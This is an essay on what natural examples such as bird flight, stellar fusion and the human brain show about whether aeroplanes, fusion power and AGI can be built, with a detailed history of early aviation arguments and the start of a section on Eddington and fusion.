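# Birds, stars and brains: what a working example in nature shows about whether a technology can be achieved

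## What a natural example can and cannot prove

A natural example of a technology is something in nature that already does what engineers want a machine to do. Birds are the oldest case. They are heavier than air and fly under their own power, and inventors could observe them throughout the history of attempts to build a flying machine. Stars release energy by fusing light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, and since the middle of the twentieth century physicists have tried to build power stations that use the same kind of reaction. The human brain is the natural example for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human.

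A working example in nature shows that a thing can exist, which rules out one way that a project to build it could fail. People often go further and argue that because birds fly, engineers can build a flying machine, or that because brains think, engineers can build a thinking one. From there it is easy to conclude that they will do so soon. The example is much weaker evidence that we can build the thing than that it can exist, and weaker still that we will build it soon.

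### Possible and achievable

Something is possible, in the sense used here, if and only if it is consistent with the laws of nature. This is the standard definition of physical possibility given in *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Something is achievable if engineers with realistic knowledge, materials, money and time could bring it about. Everything achievable is possible, but some possible things are not achievable. The encyclopedia's example of a technological limit is that one cannot travel from Rome to New York in less than three hours, although no law of nature forbids a quicker trip.

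The physicist David Deutsch also separates whether something is possible from how hard it is to achieve. He proposed constructor theory, which restates physics as an account of which transformations something could cause, which it could not, and why. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) calls an obstacle "parochial" if it comes down to a lack of knowledge or wealth, and holds that such obstacles never make a task impossible. He also holds that, with the right knowledge, someone could perform any possible task as accurately as they liked, short of perfection. But this puts no limit on how long that knowledge takes to find or how much it costs to use.

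Most philosophers agree that whatever is actual is possible, so seeing a bird fly is enough to know that flight breaks no law of nature. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the actual is a poor guide to possibilities that nobody has yet realised. The aeroplane was such a possibility before the Wright brothers, so anyone who inferred from birds that aeroplanes were possible needed some reason to treat the two as the same kind of thing.

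### The specification

Whether a technology is possible depends on the task, scale, cost and conditions that the engineered version must meet. Deutsch includes much of this in his definition of a task, which must state the permitted energy sources and waste products as well as the desired result. His example is turning a mass m of hydrogen into a mass M of gold with an energy of at most E. Relativity forbids this whenever E is less than (M − m)c², because the energy has to make up any mass that the hydrogen lacks. With enough energy, the task becomes possible. So whether gold can be made from hydrogen depends on the masses and energy specified.

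Deutsch also lists controlled fusion among the technologies whose possibility people dispute, and remarks that aeroplanes were once similarly controversial. Natural examples of fusion and flight did not settle these disputes, because people doubted whether humans could achieve them with machines. A sceptic about fusion power can accept that the Sun fuses hydrogen continuously and still doubt that a machine small enough to build could do the same and yield useful power, since the Sun holds its fuel together by its own enormous weight. A sceptic about aeroplanes could accept that birds fly and still doubt that wings would carry a man, since weight grows faster than wing area as a flyer gets bigger.

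With AGI, the specification itself is disputed. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, report no academic consensus on what would qualify. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences because there are tasks no human can learn. On that reading, the brain is not an example of AGI. This objection has force if "general" is meant literally, but the more modest specification given above takes human performance as its standard, so the brain meets it by definition.

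### Proofs with and without instructions

An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to a case of it. The term is common in mathematics, where some proofs construct the object and others show only that one must exist. For example, a proof of the second kind shows that there are irrational numbers a and b (numbers that are not fractions of whole numbers) for which a^b is rational. If √2^√2 is rational, then a = b = √2 works. If it is irrational, then a = √2^√2 and b = √2 work, because a^b = (√2)² = 2. Either way a suitable pair exists, but the proof does not show which pair it is.

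The mathematician Hermann Weyl criticized existence proofs that don't show how to construct the object, writing that they "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". *Constructive Mathematics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that constructive mathematicians read "there exists" strictly as "we can construct" and accept a proof of existence only if it contains a procedure for producing the object.

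A natural example is not exactly a constructive proof or a non-constructive one. Engineers can find a bird, weigh it, film it and cut it open, but they don't have a procedure for making one. Birds come from other birds and, much further back, from evolution, and a workshop can use neither method. For someone who wants to build, a natural example therefore serves as a non-constructive proof, with the considerable advantage that it can be studied.

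The history of communications shows how long it can take to find a working procedure for something already proved possible. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that a noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information, and proved that codes approaching this limit must exist. His proof was statistical. It showed that among all the ways of assigning random codes to messages, at least one must come close to the limit. Shannon's own scheme was useless in practice because a codebook with a random code for every possible thousand-bit message would not fit on all the hard drives in the world, according to MIT News. Researchers spent the next 45 years looking for codes that worked. Their proposals, MIT News reports, tended to stall at a rate that in practical systems might be only half of Shannon's limit. When the search ended in the 1990s, the best-performing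 code turned out to be one that the field had ignored for more than 30 years.

Everyone in that search knew that the answer existed, but nobody could have said in 1948 whether finding it would take five years or fifty. Logic has a purer version of this difficulty. Under Markov's principle, if it would be a contradiction for every term in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s to be 0, then some term is 1. Someone who checks the terms one by one is bound to reach that 1, but may not do so before the end of the universe. Most constructive mathematicians regard the principle with suspicion. Similarly, there can be overwhelming support for a prediction that something will happen and none for a prediction of when.

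### Templates and human demonstrations

A natural example can prove that something is possible, and it can also serve as a design to copy. Inventors who copied the bird were committed to flapping wings, while those who took it only as proof that a heavy body can fly were free to find another method. Daniel Kokotajlo points out in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay on forecasting AI, that aeroplanes turned out not to need birds' energy efficiency, flapping, or ability to soar and take off from rough ground. His point is that an example can be a sound proof even if it is a bad design to copy. Showing that brains and computers work differently therefore gives a reason not to copy the brain, but doesn't show whether AGI is possible.

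A first working device built by people is a different kind of evidence from a natural example. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy* that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" to it. He argued that the only secret about the atomic bomb the United States might have kept was that it could make one. Once that was known, he thought, others would make one within a few years, because scientific ability and laboratories were so widespread.

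Wiener's fifty per cent is a figure of speech and does not carry over to natural examples. Anyone who had seen a bird knew that flight was possible, but that did not put them half way to building an aeroplane. Rivals who learned of the bomb also knew that people had built it with the science, materials and money of the day, which inventors could not learn from a bird. Even so, a demonstration proves only that builders with comparable means can achieve the same thing. Wiener himself attributed the bomb to a wartime emergency that had brought Bohr, Fermi, Szilard and many others into a single project.

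### How far a natural example should move an estimate

We can use probabilities to state the difference exactly. Suppose an engineer knows of no natural example of a technology that nobody has yet built, and assigns a 20% probability that it is impossible, 40% that it is possible but not achievable by engineers this century, and 40% that it is achievable this century. The engineer then learns of a natural example that meets the technology's specification.

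Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplying the starting probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. If the technology were impossible, there could be no natural example, so the probability of "impossible" becomes zero. Suppose for now that a natural example is equally likely under "out of reach" and "achievable". That likelihood then cancels, and the probability of "achievable" becomes 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.4), or 50%.

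| Hypothesis | Before | After | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 20% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Possible, out of reach this century | 40% | 50% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Achievable this century | 40% | 50% | 47.5% | 50% |

The two right-hand columns repeat the calculation for an engineer who began with only 5% on "impossible". The same discovery now raises the probability of "achievable" by two and a half percentage points. In general, if i is the starting probability of "impossible", the example multiplies the probability of "achievable" by 1/(1 − i), which is 1.25 for the first engineer and about 1.05 for the second. The engineer's initial doubt about possibility limits the gain, and the probability of "out of reach" rises in the same proportion. A human demonstration to the same specification would also rule out "out of reach", raising "achievable" to 100% for both engineers.

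Some people seriously doubt that AGI is possible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that it is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems one would need to model to produce it. But this argument is about machines, and a reader who accepts it will deny that a brain is an example of AGI, so for that reader the 20% does not drop to zero.

The table's results depend heavily on the assumption of equal likelihood, which may well fail for particular examples. Suppose that the example, with all its details, is twice as likely if the technology is achievable as if it is out of reach, perhaps because the natural system is small, runs on little power and operates at room temperature. The first engineer's initial 40% then rises to 67%. Now suppose the example is only half as likely if the technology is achievable, perhaps because the natural system works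 only at a size or pressure that no workshop could approach. The 40% then falls to 33%. At a ratio of two thirds the estimate stays at 40%, and below that ratio an engineer who has just learned for certain that the thing is possible should be less hopeful of building it than before.

Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Everyone who has estimated the prospects of flight already knew about birds, so an engineer's opinion presumably takes them into account, and raising it because of birds would count them again. The calculation shows how much of an existing opinion the example can justify.

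### Four questions to put to an example

Since removing "impossible" seldom accomplishes much, the value of a natural example lies mostly in whatever else it reveals. Four questions bring that out.

1. Does the example meet the specification? A bird is a flying thing of a certain weight that carries no passengers, and the probability of "impossible" drops to zero only for what the example in fact does.

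2. Can engineers reproduce its conditions? Deutsch considers the extreme case of a transformation that requires conditions from the early universe, which nobody could supply today whatever they knew. Such a thing could have happened once, and would count as possible, and engineers would still have no way to repeat it.

3. Can engineers find its method, or a different method that does the same job? Studying the specimen may help, as it could not for Shannon's successors, who had no specimen. It may also mislead, if it persuades people to copy features that matter only to the animal.

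4. Does the example bear on dates? By itself it does not, since birds had been flying for a very long time before anyone built an aeroplane. Kokotajlo's suggestion is that an example can help with dates if someone has identified the key variable, the quantity whose growth makes the engineering problem solvable. For flight he proposes engine power per kilogram, with bird muscle as the level to reach. A forecaster would then need a measurement of the natural system and a trend in the engineered one, and some reason to think that the remaining problems would yield quickly once the two met. Kokotajlo calls the precedent of flight only weak evidence about AI, and says he would like to see a more thorough study of other cases in which people tried to design something with an obvious biological analogue.

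## Birds and the invention of the aeroplane

Everyone who tried to build a flying machine had watched birds. Some inventors took birds as proof that a heavy body can support itself in the air, while some eminent scientists concluded from the same animals that a machine would never carry a person. What birds proved about human flight is a separate question from whether studying them helped people achieve it sooner.

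### Hopes and doubts drawn from birds

The argument from birds was in print at least half a century before the Wright brothers flew. In 1848 a writer in *Scientific American* reasoned that since birds and insects fly, a larger machine should be able to as well. He did not expect one soon, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2021), which reprints parts of the article. Another contributor to the magazine was more cautious. His March 1869 article *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* called flying "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable" until someone found a material that was both very strong and very light. In this report's terms, he thought flight was possible but not achievable in 1869.

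Wilbur Wright made a more careful version of the hopeful argument in a letter to the Smithsonian Institution on 30 May 1899, reprinted in *In Their Own Words*. He wrote that human flight was "only a question of knowledge and skill", partly because a bird chasing an insect performs feats that take three or four times the effort of ordinary flying. A bird must therefore have strength to spare, and a flyer with much less might still manage to fly straight. Wilbur was using the bird to estimate how hard simple flight is, which goes further than observing that birds fly.

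Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, drew the opposite conclusion from flying animals in "The Problem of a Flying Machine", an 1888 essay in *Popular Science Monthly*. He held that no flying animal weighs much more than fifty pounds (23 kg), a limit that no species had passed, and that an animal's body is a far more effective machine than any that people could make. He reasoned that a flying machine with its fuel and engineer would have to weigh at least three or four hundred pounds, and concluded that it was physically impossible.

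Simon Newcomb, probably the best-known American astronomer of the time, took up the theme in a magazine article of September 1901, *Is the Airship Coming?*, and again in *The Independent*. Today in Science History dates the second article to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights' first powered flight. Newcomb reprinted the later article in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906) and noted in the preface that he had mixed in some of the 1901 text.

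Newcomb was right when he wrote that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly". A bird steers itself with its own brain and nerves, whereas an aircraft has to carry a man to steer it. The man adds about 150 pounds of dead weight, a load no bird carries.

He also listed disadvantages of the machine. In his view, no motor could match the flexibility with which muscle pulls and pushes. An aeroplane stays up only because it moves, so a pilot who slows down to land begins to fall. If the engine fails, the machine drops "like a wounded bird", whereas a steamship with a broken engine still floats. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had already answered part of these objections by making some two thousand glides without an engine between 1891 and 1896. A flyer without power keeps up its speed by descending, and birds land in much the same way.

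By the end of the essay, Newcomb had moved from saying that birds prove nothing about human flight to saying that he had something close to proof that people could not build a flying machine with existing means. He said it had been demonstrated, as completely as any physical fact could be, that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces would make a practicable flying machine. Such a claim needed a law of nature to support it, and he thought he had one in the way weight grows with size.

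### How size affects the power needed to fly

If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. From this Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible flying machine would be the first to succeed. In 1901 he predicted that it would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. (In fact the American physicist Samuel Langley had flown an unpiloted steam-powered model weighing about 11 kg for the better part of a kilometre in 1896.)

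The geometry is correct, but it does not lead where Newcomb took it. The lift on a wing is

lift = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the air. In level flight the lift equals the weight. Now take two flyers of the same shape, one larger than the other, and fly them at the same angle, so that C is the same for both. Then V² has to grow in proportion to mass divided by wing area.

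Mass m grows as the cube of length and wing area as the square, so wing area grows as m^(2/3). Mass divided by wing area therefore grows as m^(1/3). The speed needed to stay up grows as the square root of that, m^(1/6), so a larger flyer has to fly faster.

Power is drag times speed. Flyers of the same shape at the same angle have roughly the same ratio of lift to drag, so drag is a fixed fraction of weight. The power needed per kilogram is therefore proportional to speed, so it also grows as m^(1/6).

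This increase is slow, since a flyer has to become 64 times heavier before it needs twice the power per kilogram. The Wright Flyer of 1903 weighed about 340 kg with its pilot, 34 times as much as a large 10 kg swan. The sixth root of 34 is about 1.8, so a swan enlarged to the weight of the Flyer would need only about 1.8 times as much power per kilogram.

Newcomb reached a more pessimistic conclusion because he in effect kept the speed fixed. At a fixed speed, each square metre of wing can lift only as much as before, but in the enlarged swan each would have to support about 3.2 times as much weight, so the bird could not take off. Newcomb gave the correction in the same essay, where he explained that at any given inclination there is some speed at which a flat plane will "bear any required weight". He reckoned that one ten feet square could hold up a man at a few hundred feet per second.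 But he treated this as a separate matter, with its own difficulties of propellers and landing, and did not revise the scaling argument.

Larger birds also tend to get less power from each kilogram of muscle, because muscle delivers power in strokes and long wings beat more slowly than short ones. The power needed per kilogram of bird rises with size, so above some size a bird can't produce enough power to fly by flapping. *Lessons from natural flight for aviation* (Harvey, de Croon and colleagues, 2023) gives related reasons why flapping becomes impractical at very large wingspans, including heavier loads on the flapping mechanism. An engine that turns a propeller doesn't have to slow down when the wings are longer, so the size limit on flapping animals doesn't apply to aircraft.

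### Which premise failed

LeConte's limit of fifty pounds fits living birds fairly well, but some extinct flying animals were much heavier. Many recent estimates put the weight of *Quetzalcoatlus*, a flying reptile with a wingspan of around ten metres, at perhaps 200 kg or more. LeConte was right that a piloted machine would weigh hundreds of pounds. The 1903 Flyer weighed about 745 pounds with its pilot, some fifteen times his limit.

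The premise that failed was that people could not build anything as effective as an animal. It was true in many ways, since no machine of 1903 could feed itself, perch on a branch or soar for hours, and the Flyer used far more energy than a bird to move a given weight. But the Flyer could fly without matching birds in these ways, because it had enough wing and power for its weight. The natural limit came partly from demands that the Wrights could ignore, such as having to hatch from an egg, find food and take off using muscles.

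Newcomb's law failed because it applied only to machines "on the same model". Alexander Graham Bell had objected that one could escape the law by changing the design as the machine grew, in effect joining many small machines together, and Newcomb called this "quite true". But he thought mainly of flocks of birds and watch-case machines, and asked how anyone would combine their efforts.

The Wrights avoided this problem more simply, by using much larger wings. A large swan has about two thirds of a square metre of wing, and if it grew to 340 kg without changing shape it would have about 7 square metres. The Flyer had about 47. Each square metre therefore carried only about 7 kg, roughly half the load on a square metre of a swan's wing, so the Flyer could stay up at a lower speed than the swan. Its wings were cloth on wooden frames, one pair above the other, with diagonal wires between them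 to keep the structure stiff.

In 1901 Newcomb said that a flying machine able to carry a man would need a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. The Wright brothers got their stiffness from the arrangement of the parts instead of from such a metal.

*The Limits of Flight*, in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, reported in October 1908 that Newcomb still did not share the public's belief in rapid progress, although Wilbur Wright had been flying before crowds in France since August. Yet in 1903 Newcomb had thought it "quite likely" that people in the new century would find natural forces to carry them between continents faster than any bird. The 1906 reprint weakened this to "not impossible".

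Birds proved that a body of around 10 kg can fly on muscle power. Extending that result to a machine of 340 kg required an argument about size. LeConte and Newcomb were right to ask for one, but their own arguments were wrong. Correct scaling shows that the larger machine needs somewhat more power per kilogram, so the remaining question was about engines and wings.

### What the inventors took from birds

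The English baronet George Cayley invented the fixed-wing glider. Harvey and colleagues report that his notebooks from the end of the eighteenth century describe how herons, caterpillars and sea lions move. His most important idea was to get lift from a fixed wing and thrust from something else, whereas a bird's flapping wings provide both. The model glider he made in 1804 had a kite for its wing. Harvey and colleagues credit the separation of lift, propulsion and control with setting the course of fixed-wing design for the next hundred years.

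Lilienthal took more from nature. He and his brother Gustav studied storks, then measured the forces on flat and curved surfaces carried through the air on a rotating arm. The curved surfaces, shaped like a section through a bird's wing, gave much more lift at small angles than the flat ones. He published the results in 1889 as *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. According to Harvey and colleagues, the standard equation for the coefficient of lift, the C in the formula above, first appeared in that book. Aircraft designers use this coefficient every day.

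Lilienthal balanced his gliders by swinging his body from side to side. Octave Chanute, an American engineer who collected and published what others had learned about flight, thought Lilienthal was working on the right problem. In *Aeroplanes* (1893), Chanute called balance perhaps the most important problem inventors had to solve, and praised the effort "to learn the science of the bird". He also noted that the four men who had earlier partly succeeded in soaring had each broken a leg. In 1896 Lilienthal lost control of a glider and died of his injuries.

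Wilbur Wright thought that Lilienthal's method was at fault, as well as his lack of practice. In a letter of 13 May 1900, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he wrote that watching birds had convinced him that they regain their balance by "more positive and energetic methods" than shifting weight. He had watched buzzards and believed that they righted themselves by twisting their wingtips. The brothers built gliders whose wings a pilot could twist with cables, so that one side lifted more than the other and the machine rolled. This technique, called wing warping, is the clearest case of a bird-like feature on the first aeroplane.

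Whether the brothers got the idea from birds is less clear. Harvey and colleagues note that Wilbur implied they did and that Orville disagreed. Orville later compared the bird to a magician, whose methods an onlooker can spot only after working out how the trick is done. Wise Quotes' *Orville Wright Quotes* gives the remark without a source, but it is usually traced to a letter he wrote to Horace Lytle in December 1941. In that letter he also said he could think of nothing the brothers had first learned by watching birds. He said they had worked out certain principles and then looked to see whether birds used them.

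Wilbur's 1900 letter is much better evidence of the idea's origin than Orville's account, since Wilbur wrote it during the work, while Orville was recalling events from four decades before. But the letter doesn't settle the matter, because someone who had already thought of twisting a wing would notice buzzards doing it, as Orville described.

The Wright brothers also gave different accounts of why they took up flying. In *How We Made the First Flight*, Orville recalled that a book on ornithology had aroused their interest in 1899, and that they could see nothing in a bird that people could not build on a larger scale. Newcomb would soon argue in print that the larger scale was the whole difficulty. Wilbur said in 1901 that his interest dated from Lilienthal's death, according to the Library of Congress exhibition *The Wrights*. In his letter to the Smithsonian, he traced it to the flying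 toys he built as a boy. If Wilbur's accounts are right, Lilienthal's gliding and the toys did at least as much as birds to interest him in flight.

The table sets the Flyer beside a bird, function by function.

| Function | Bird | Wright Flyer, 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | Curved, flapping wings | Curved wings that do not flap |
| Thrust | The same wings | Two propellers and a petrol engine |
| Balance from side to side | Changes in the shape and twist of the wings | Twisting of the wings by cable |
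| Nose up or down | Tail, and movement of the wings fore and aft | A small horizontal surface ahead of the wings |
| Steering left and right | Wings and a flat tail, with no upright fin | An upright rudder at the back |
| Take-off | Legs and wings | A rail on the ground, into a strong wind |

The curve and the twist of the wings are the bird-like features. Aircraft today still have curved wings, but within about a decade most builders had replaced the twist with ailerons, hinged flaps on a rigid wing. Birds have no upright rudder. The brothers added one because they found, by flying their glider, that twisting the wings also made it swing sideways.

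The Wright brothers learned much of the rest from experiment. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. In a letter reproduced by Shapell, an American collection of historical manuscripts, Orville wrote that the 1901 trials had shown the tables they relied on to be faulty, and that "laboratory work" had made the powered machine possible. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested perhaps two hundred model wings. They could not have got such data from birds, because nobody can change the curve of a bird's wing a little at a time while keeping everything else constant.

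Orville's remark about the magician also fits what happened after 1903. Harvey and colleagues write that most progress in aviation over the following century came from engineering theory and experiment, and that engineers' tools then helped biologists to understand animals. High-speed photographs accurate enough to follow a pigeon's wings appeared in a biology journal only in 1948. In 1973, when passenger jets had been crossing the Atlantic for years, the zoologist Torkel Weis-Fogh explained one of the ways insects get their surprisingly high lift. Engineers had built aeroplanes without a full explanation of animal flight, which later came partly from people who knew about machines.

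### The machines that did copy the bird

The history of ornithopters, aircraft that fly by flapping their wings, suggests that strictly imitating birds would have hindered the invention of the aeroplane. Leonardo da Vinci drew several ornithopters, most of them powered by the pilot's muscles. Harvey and colleagues write that these designs would not have flown and that it was fortunate nobody seems to have built them. Even Lilienthal, whose fixed wings worked, tried to add a single-cylinder engine to a flapping machine, which Harvey and colleagues call an unhelpful distraction.

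The two best-documented crewed ornithopter flights came from the University of Toronto, about a century after the Wrights. In July 2006 an engine-powered ornithopter built by James DeLaurier's group flew for 14 seconds, with a small jet to help it take off. In August 2010 Todd Reichert pedalled the human-powered *Snowbird*, which had a 32-metre wingspan, for about 19 seconds after a car had towed it into the air. Harvey and colleagues call the *Snowbird* the first human-powered ornithopter to fly straight and level, but they date its flight to 2006, which is when the engine-powered machine flew.

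Reports also credit Adalbert Schmid, a German builder, with flights of up to fifteen minutes in partly flapping machines in the 1940s. If they are accurate, flapping flight came about forty years after propeller flight, rather than a hundred. Either way, the people who achieved it had far better materials than the first aeroplane builders and a mature theory of aerodynamics.

The comparison isn't quite fair, since few people had reason to work on ornithopters after 1903, and more effort would presumably have produced a working one sooner. But before 1903 ornithopters had received more effort than fixed-wing aircraft, because flapping was the obvious method and inventors had been attempting it for centuries.

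Flapping works well for small machines. Harvey and colleagues explain that it becomes viable as wingspans shrink, and that at small sizes it may use less power than a comparable fixed wing. Harvard's RoboBee, an insect-sized flying robot, flaps its wings, and so does the somewhat larger DelFly Nimble from Delft. Birds were a usable model for bird-sized machines, but inventors who wanted to carry people had different requirements.

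### Engines and the date of the first flight

The propeller-driven aeroplane needed a light enough engine, and Kokotajlo argues that this determined when it was invented. Before he had any data, he guessed that engine power per kilogram was the key variable. He then had a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect the power and weight of historical engines, and plotted their power per kilogram by year against a bar for bird muscle. The trend rises over time and reaches the bar at about the time of the Wright Flyer, whose own engine came close to bird muscle.

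He had previously heard the Wrights' story told as one of insight and experiment, centred on birds and wind tunnels. He infers from the graph that insight determined who invented the aeroplane and the engine determined the decade of its invention.

He expects this because a stronger engine makes every other part of the problem easier. If engines were a hundred times more powerful for their weight, he suggests, a crude and wasteful craft with rotors on its tips would fly, and nobody would need the Wrights' insights. He means that with more power a larger share of designs will work, so inventors will find one sooner, not that Leonardo's machine would have flown with a bigger engine.

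At least one inventor identified a key variable before the aeroplane was invented. *The Dominion of the Air*, a history of flight, recounts that in the early 1890s Hiram Maxim, an American-born engineer working in England, held that a flying machine needed an engine with at least as much power for its weight as a bird can develop. He said that a goose carries about 150 pounds for each horsepower, and an albatross or vulture about 250.

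The 1903 Flyer had an engine of roughly 12 horsepower and carried about 62 pounds per horsepower. It needed well over twice as much power per pound as Maxim estimated for a goose.

Kokotajlo acknowledges several of the graph's limits. He and Nanjajjar could not find power or weight figures for many of the engines they had heard of. Most of the steam points use the weight of a whole locomotive, so the engine alone would have a higher power-to-weight ratio, perhaps twice as high. The bar for birds comes from a single species, although he thinks doubling or halving it would not change the graph much.

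The power per kilogram of bird muscle is a guide to what a flying machine needs only to within a factor of two or three. The scaling argument implies that a machine of the Flyer's weight with the proportions of a bird would need about 1.8 times the bird's power per kilogram. A larger wing lowers this figure and more drag raises it, and a builder can also give more of the total weight to the engine. The resulting uncertainty about when powered flight becomes possible may be only a few years if engine power per kilogram is rising quickly, but could be decades if it is rising slowly.

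The more serious difficulty is that the graph shows one invention and one trend, while other things were improving in the same years. Lilienthal had published his measurements, thousands of people had seen photographs of his glides, and Chanute had gathered the scattered record of earlier attempts into a book. A graph of published knowledge about flight would also rise towards 1903. Kokotajlo guessed the variable before he had the data, which counts in his favour, as does Maxim's threshold, but we cannot tell from a single case which of several rising trends mattered.

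### Control as the bottleneck

Wilbur Wright gave a rival explanation in a September 1901 lecture to engineers in Chicago, republished by HackerNoon as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. He said that men already knew how to build wings that would carry an engine and an engineer, and engines light and powerful enough to drive them, but couldn't balance and steer the machine. Once they solved that problem, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived", because every other difficulty was minor.

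Wilbur's evidence was Maxim's own machine. It weighed 8,000 pounds, lifted itself from its track and reached 30 to 40 miles an hour, but failed because its operators could not control it. Wilbur said this happened in 1893, so in his view engines had been good enough for most of a decade and people were still not flying.

Newcomb had drawn a different lesson from the same experiment. Maxim had not followed up his apparent success, and Newcomb took this as a sign that the difficulties could not be overcome.

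In the lecture, Wilbur also said that someone who merely watches a bird supposes it has nothing to think of but flapping, when flapping is "a very small part of its mental labor" (reproduced in Historical Snaps' *Wilbur Wright Quote On Learning Through Experience*, 2024). He then dropped a sheet of paper. Instead of settling gently, it turned over and darted about, and he compared it to an untrained horse that a pilot would have to learn to ride. For centuries, the flapping of birds had drawn attention away from control, which Wilbur thought mattered most.

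Langley's failure also shows that a much better engine was not enough. His full-sized machine of 1903 had an engine of about 52 horsepower that weighed roughly 200 pounds. It produced about four times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine. The machine fell into the Potomac River in October and again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew. Langley blamed the launching gear and others blamed a weak structure, so the crashes are not a clean test of control.

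According to a letter of January 1904 in the Shapell collection, the Wrights' engine ran below its intended speed in flight but still had "a surplus of power over that required for horizontal flight". The Wrights had not needed a specialist to make it. They asked well-known car makers for a motor but received no favourable answer, so they designed their own, and their mechanic Charles Taylor built it in the bicycle shop in about six weeks.

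Both accounts have a weakness. The engine was plainly not delaying the Wrights in 1903, since a bicycle mechanic could build it in six weeks, but one would also expect this if engines had improved for decades and had only recently become good enough. Chanute reported in The Popular Science Monthly (1904) that petrol engines were still becoming lighter and more efficient. Wilbur's confidence about wings was premature. Months after his lecture, the brothers were testing model wings in their wind tunnel because the published figures had proved unreliable.

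Kokotajlo anticipates the point about control. He writes that someone in 1895 could plausibly have argued that powered flight was far off because nobody understood how birds steer and stay balanced. That person would have been wrong, he says, because control was not difficult enough to cause much delay. If Maxim's trials in the early 1890s mark when engines became good enough, control and aerodynamics took about ten more years. That is short compared with the centuries of earlier failure, but rather long for someone using a forecast to decide what to build next year.

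His claim that brute power can replace insight is weaker for control than for lift. His imagined rotor craft has a low centre of gravity, apparently to keep it upright, but this does not stabilise a craft that hangs from rotors fixed to its frame, because when the craft tips, the thrust tips with it and nothing pulls it level again. Helicopters briefly lifted pilots off the ground in 1907, but nobody flew one with good control until the mid-1930s. Engines by then had many times the power per kilogram of the Wrights', but the extra power had not solved the balancing problem.

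For aeroplanes, the nearest thing to an experiment took place in France. The Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in Paris in November 1906 with an engine of about 50 horsepower and only rudimentary control. Henry Farman did not complete a circular kilometre until January 1908. That August, Wilbur Wright's steep banked turns near Le Mans astonished the French aviators watching.

Word of the Wrights' gliders had reached Paris through Chanute in 1903, so the French work was not wholly independent. The French work still suggests that without the Wrights somebody would have left the ground under power within a few years, much as Kokotajlo says. An aeroplane that the pilot could turn at will was harder to build, and the Wrights' work on balancing an aircraft probably saved some years there.

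Kokotajlo draws a parallel with AI, comparing the computing that a human brain does in a lifetime to bird muscle. How much the study of birds could have mattered to the aeroplane depends partly on what the bottleneck was. If the date of the first powered hop depended on engines, watching buzzards could not have brought it forward much. If the date of a useful aeroplane depended on control, and Wilbur did get the idea of twisting a wing from a buzzard, then birds may have brought it forward by years, though not decades.

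But birds kept inventors attached to flapping for a long time, and the condor discouraged LeConte and Newcomb. Kites and windmills could also have suggested the fixed wing and the propeller to people who had never looked closely at a bird. Overall, birds seem more likely to have persuaded people to try than to have shortened the work once someone had started.

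## Stars and controlled fusion

People have always been able to watch birds fly, but until the twentieth century nobody knew that the Sun's source of energy was something engineers might want to copy. A 1920 lecture presented both the theory that stars run on nuclear fusion and the hope of using the same energy on Earth.

### Eddington's forecast

The British astronomer Arthur Eddington gave the lecture in Cardiff (*Eddington in Cardiff 100 years ago today*, 2020). Most of his colleagues still said that the Sun made its heat by slowly shrinking under its own weight, although Lord Kelvin had calculated that this would make it only about 20 million years old. In *The Internal Constitution of the Stars*, Eddington (1920) argued that the Sun was far older. One of his tests used Delta Cephei, a star that brightens and dims about every five days. If the star were shrinking fast enough to supply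 its own heat, that period should shorten by 40 seconds a year. Astronomers had timed it since 1785 and found that it shortened by at most a tenth of a second a year.

Eddington thought a star's heat came from inside the atom. Francis Aston had found that a helium atom weighs about 1 part in 120 less than four hydrogen atoms, so by relativity, turning hydrogen into helium must release the missing mass as energy. If just 5% of a star's mass began as hydrogen and gradually turned into heavier elements, that would supply more than enough heat.

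Eddington supported this idea by arguing from the laboratory to the star. Ernest Rutherford had been breaking up nitrogen and oxygen atoms in Cambridge, and Eddington said that what people could do there "may not be too difficult in the sun". He then argued in the opposite direction, that if stars do run on subatomic energy, this seemed to bring "a little nearer to fulfilment" the dream of controlling it for the good of the human race, "or for its suicide".

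Eddington's "a little nearer" was a fair estimate. Physicists already knew that matter contained the energy, and the stars suggested that something could release it in large amounts for a very long time. But Eddington could not say which reaction did so, and he gave no date for when people might control it.

Critics replied that the stars were too cool to fuse hydrogen. Hydrogen nuclei repel one another, and at the temperatures astronomers had calculated, hardly any would move fast enough to touch. In a 1926 book, also called *The internal constitution of the stars*, Eddington answered that the helium we handle must have formed somewhere, and told the critic to "go and find a hotter place". His argument was a correct existence proof, but it did not explain how the nuclei fused. The explanation came from quantum mechanics. In 1928 George Gamow showed that a particle can sometimes tunnel through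 an electrical barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, and in 1929 Robert Atkinson and Fritz Houtermans applied the idea to stars.

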